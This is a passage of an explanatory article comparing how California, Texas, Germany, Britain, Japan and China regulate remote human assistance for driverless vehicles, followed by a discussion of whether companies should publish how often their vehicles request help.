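Police can also issue a notice to the company when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. It makes sense to hold the company responsible, because it trains the agent and designs the software that accepts the agent's answer. However, the notice carries no set penalty, and according to the Assembly's briefing, it is unclear how the DMV will respond.

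### Texas, Germany, Britain, Japan and China

Texas requires much less. Under a 2025 law, companies have needed state authorisation since May 2026 to run driverless vehicles commercially. They certify, among other things, that a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its automated driving system fails. They must also give the state a plan with instructions for first responders on how to reach a "fleet support specialist" while the vehicles are operating. The law sets no 30-second deadline and no qualifications for the specialist. A company can use the same assistants in Texas and California, but only California checks their training.

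Germany added on-demand assistance to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. Every vehicle with an autonomous driving function needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the function off and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. Even after approval, the vehicle must stop if the manoeuvre would endanger people. This is close to Motional's procedure, except that German law makes the onboard check compulsory.

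The German act also defines the minimal risk condition as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. This partly provides the minimum standard Smith has been asking SAE for. A 2022 ordinance added demanding qualifications for supervisors, such as an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate. These might help supervisors diagnose a faulty vehicle but seem excessive for deciding whether a vehicle may cross a solid line. Germany does not set the number of vehicles per supervisor.

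Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a vehicle to travel with "no user in charge", meaning nobody on board is responsible for the driving, only if a licensed company, called the operator, is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This could cover a car that fails to ask for help as well as one that asks and gets no answer. The Act also makes it a crime for an operator to withhold or falsify certain safety information it must give the authorities. It leaves most of the detail to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

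Japan has required a permit for driverless services since April 2023, when amendments to its Road Traffic Act took effect. The operator must place a supervisor in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring station. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the vehicle's trip if it isn't. This duty addresses Bainbridge's worry that nobody would notice when an automatic alarm stopped working, but supervisors may not perform it well because the equipment should rarely fail.

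China is the only one of these countries to have set a national staffing ratio. In 2023 its transport ministry issued trial guidance that allows fully automated taxis to use remote safety staff, with the city government's consent, but requires at least one for every three vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty at a time, compared with 70 at Waymo, and about 4,200 employees to cover all the shifts.

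A fixed ratio of staff to vehicles is easy to inspect and guarantees some spare capacity in an emergency. But the right ratio depends on how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes to answer, and both change as the software improves. Under the same ratio, a fleet of 30 would also have longer waits than a fleet of 3,000. A limit on how long a vehicle may wait in a live lane would be fairer to fleets of both sizes, and a company could comply by hiring staff, improving its software or running fewer cars.

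### Should companies publish how often staff help?

A regulator could set such a limit without knowing how often vehicles request help. Markey also asked for that figure, and all seven companies refused to give it. His office argues that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, has argued that the figure would show how capable the systems are.

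The companies answer that the figure is a trade secret and that raw counts mislead, because vehicles resolve most requests themselves. The second argument has some merit. Suppose one company's cars send a request every 5 miles but resolve 90 per cent of them before anyone replies, while a second company's cars send one every 20 miles and always need the reply. The second company's cars need human help two and a half times as often, even though they send only a quarter as many requests per mile.

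For years, California made companies testing automated cars report disengagements, the occasions when the system or its test driver switched off autonomous mode. The DMV abolished those reports in 2026 because they included routine and precautionary interventions and were of little use for judging safety. Companies now report only the cases in which a test driver took over because the system had failed. The DMV could likewise count only the requests for help that a person had to answer before the vehicle could continue.

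Publishing even this number could make vehicles less safe if companies tried to lower it by having their cars ask for help less often. Suppose the company in the earlier taxi example thought each published request would cost it $5 in reputation, on top of the $2 for asking. Its taxi would then ask for help when the chance of scraping the barrier reached about 1 in 290, instead of 1 in 1,000. A regulator would need to publish crashes and traffic violations beside the request rate, so that a company could not look better by making its cars less cautious.

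The trade secret argument is less convincing. Competitors could use a request rate to estimate a company's labour costs, but Cruise published its rate in 2023. Waymo refused on the same grounds to disclose its number of stoppages in the blackout, then disclosed it three weeks later. Confidentiality is also no reason to keep request rates from a regulator. German law requires vehicle owners to store the number and times of approved manoeuvres, along with latency and commands sent from outside, and to give these data to the federal motor transport authority on request.

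In any case, a single total would not show how capable a system is, because a fleet that drives in snow and through roadworks will need more help than one that stays in sunny suburbs, even with identical software. The trend for one company in one city would be more informative. So would a breakdown by type of request, which would separate checks on whether cabins are clean from requests that relate to the driving, such as repeated questions about school buses.

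On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the remote assistance operations of companies on US roads. The senator accepted that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but argued that without oversight they could introduce new risks. A senator's letter does not oblige NHTSA to investigate. The query NHTSA opened in November, into whether Waymo's school bus recall had worked, is much narrower than the investigation Markey requested. It may reveal how often Waymo's cars sent agents requests about school buses, but it does not cover the other six companies.
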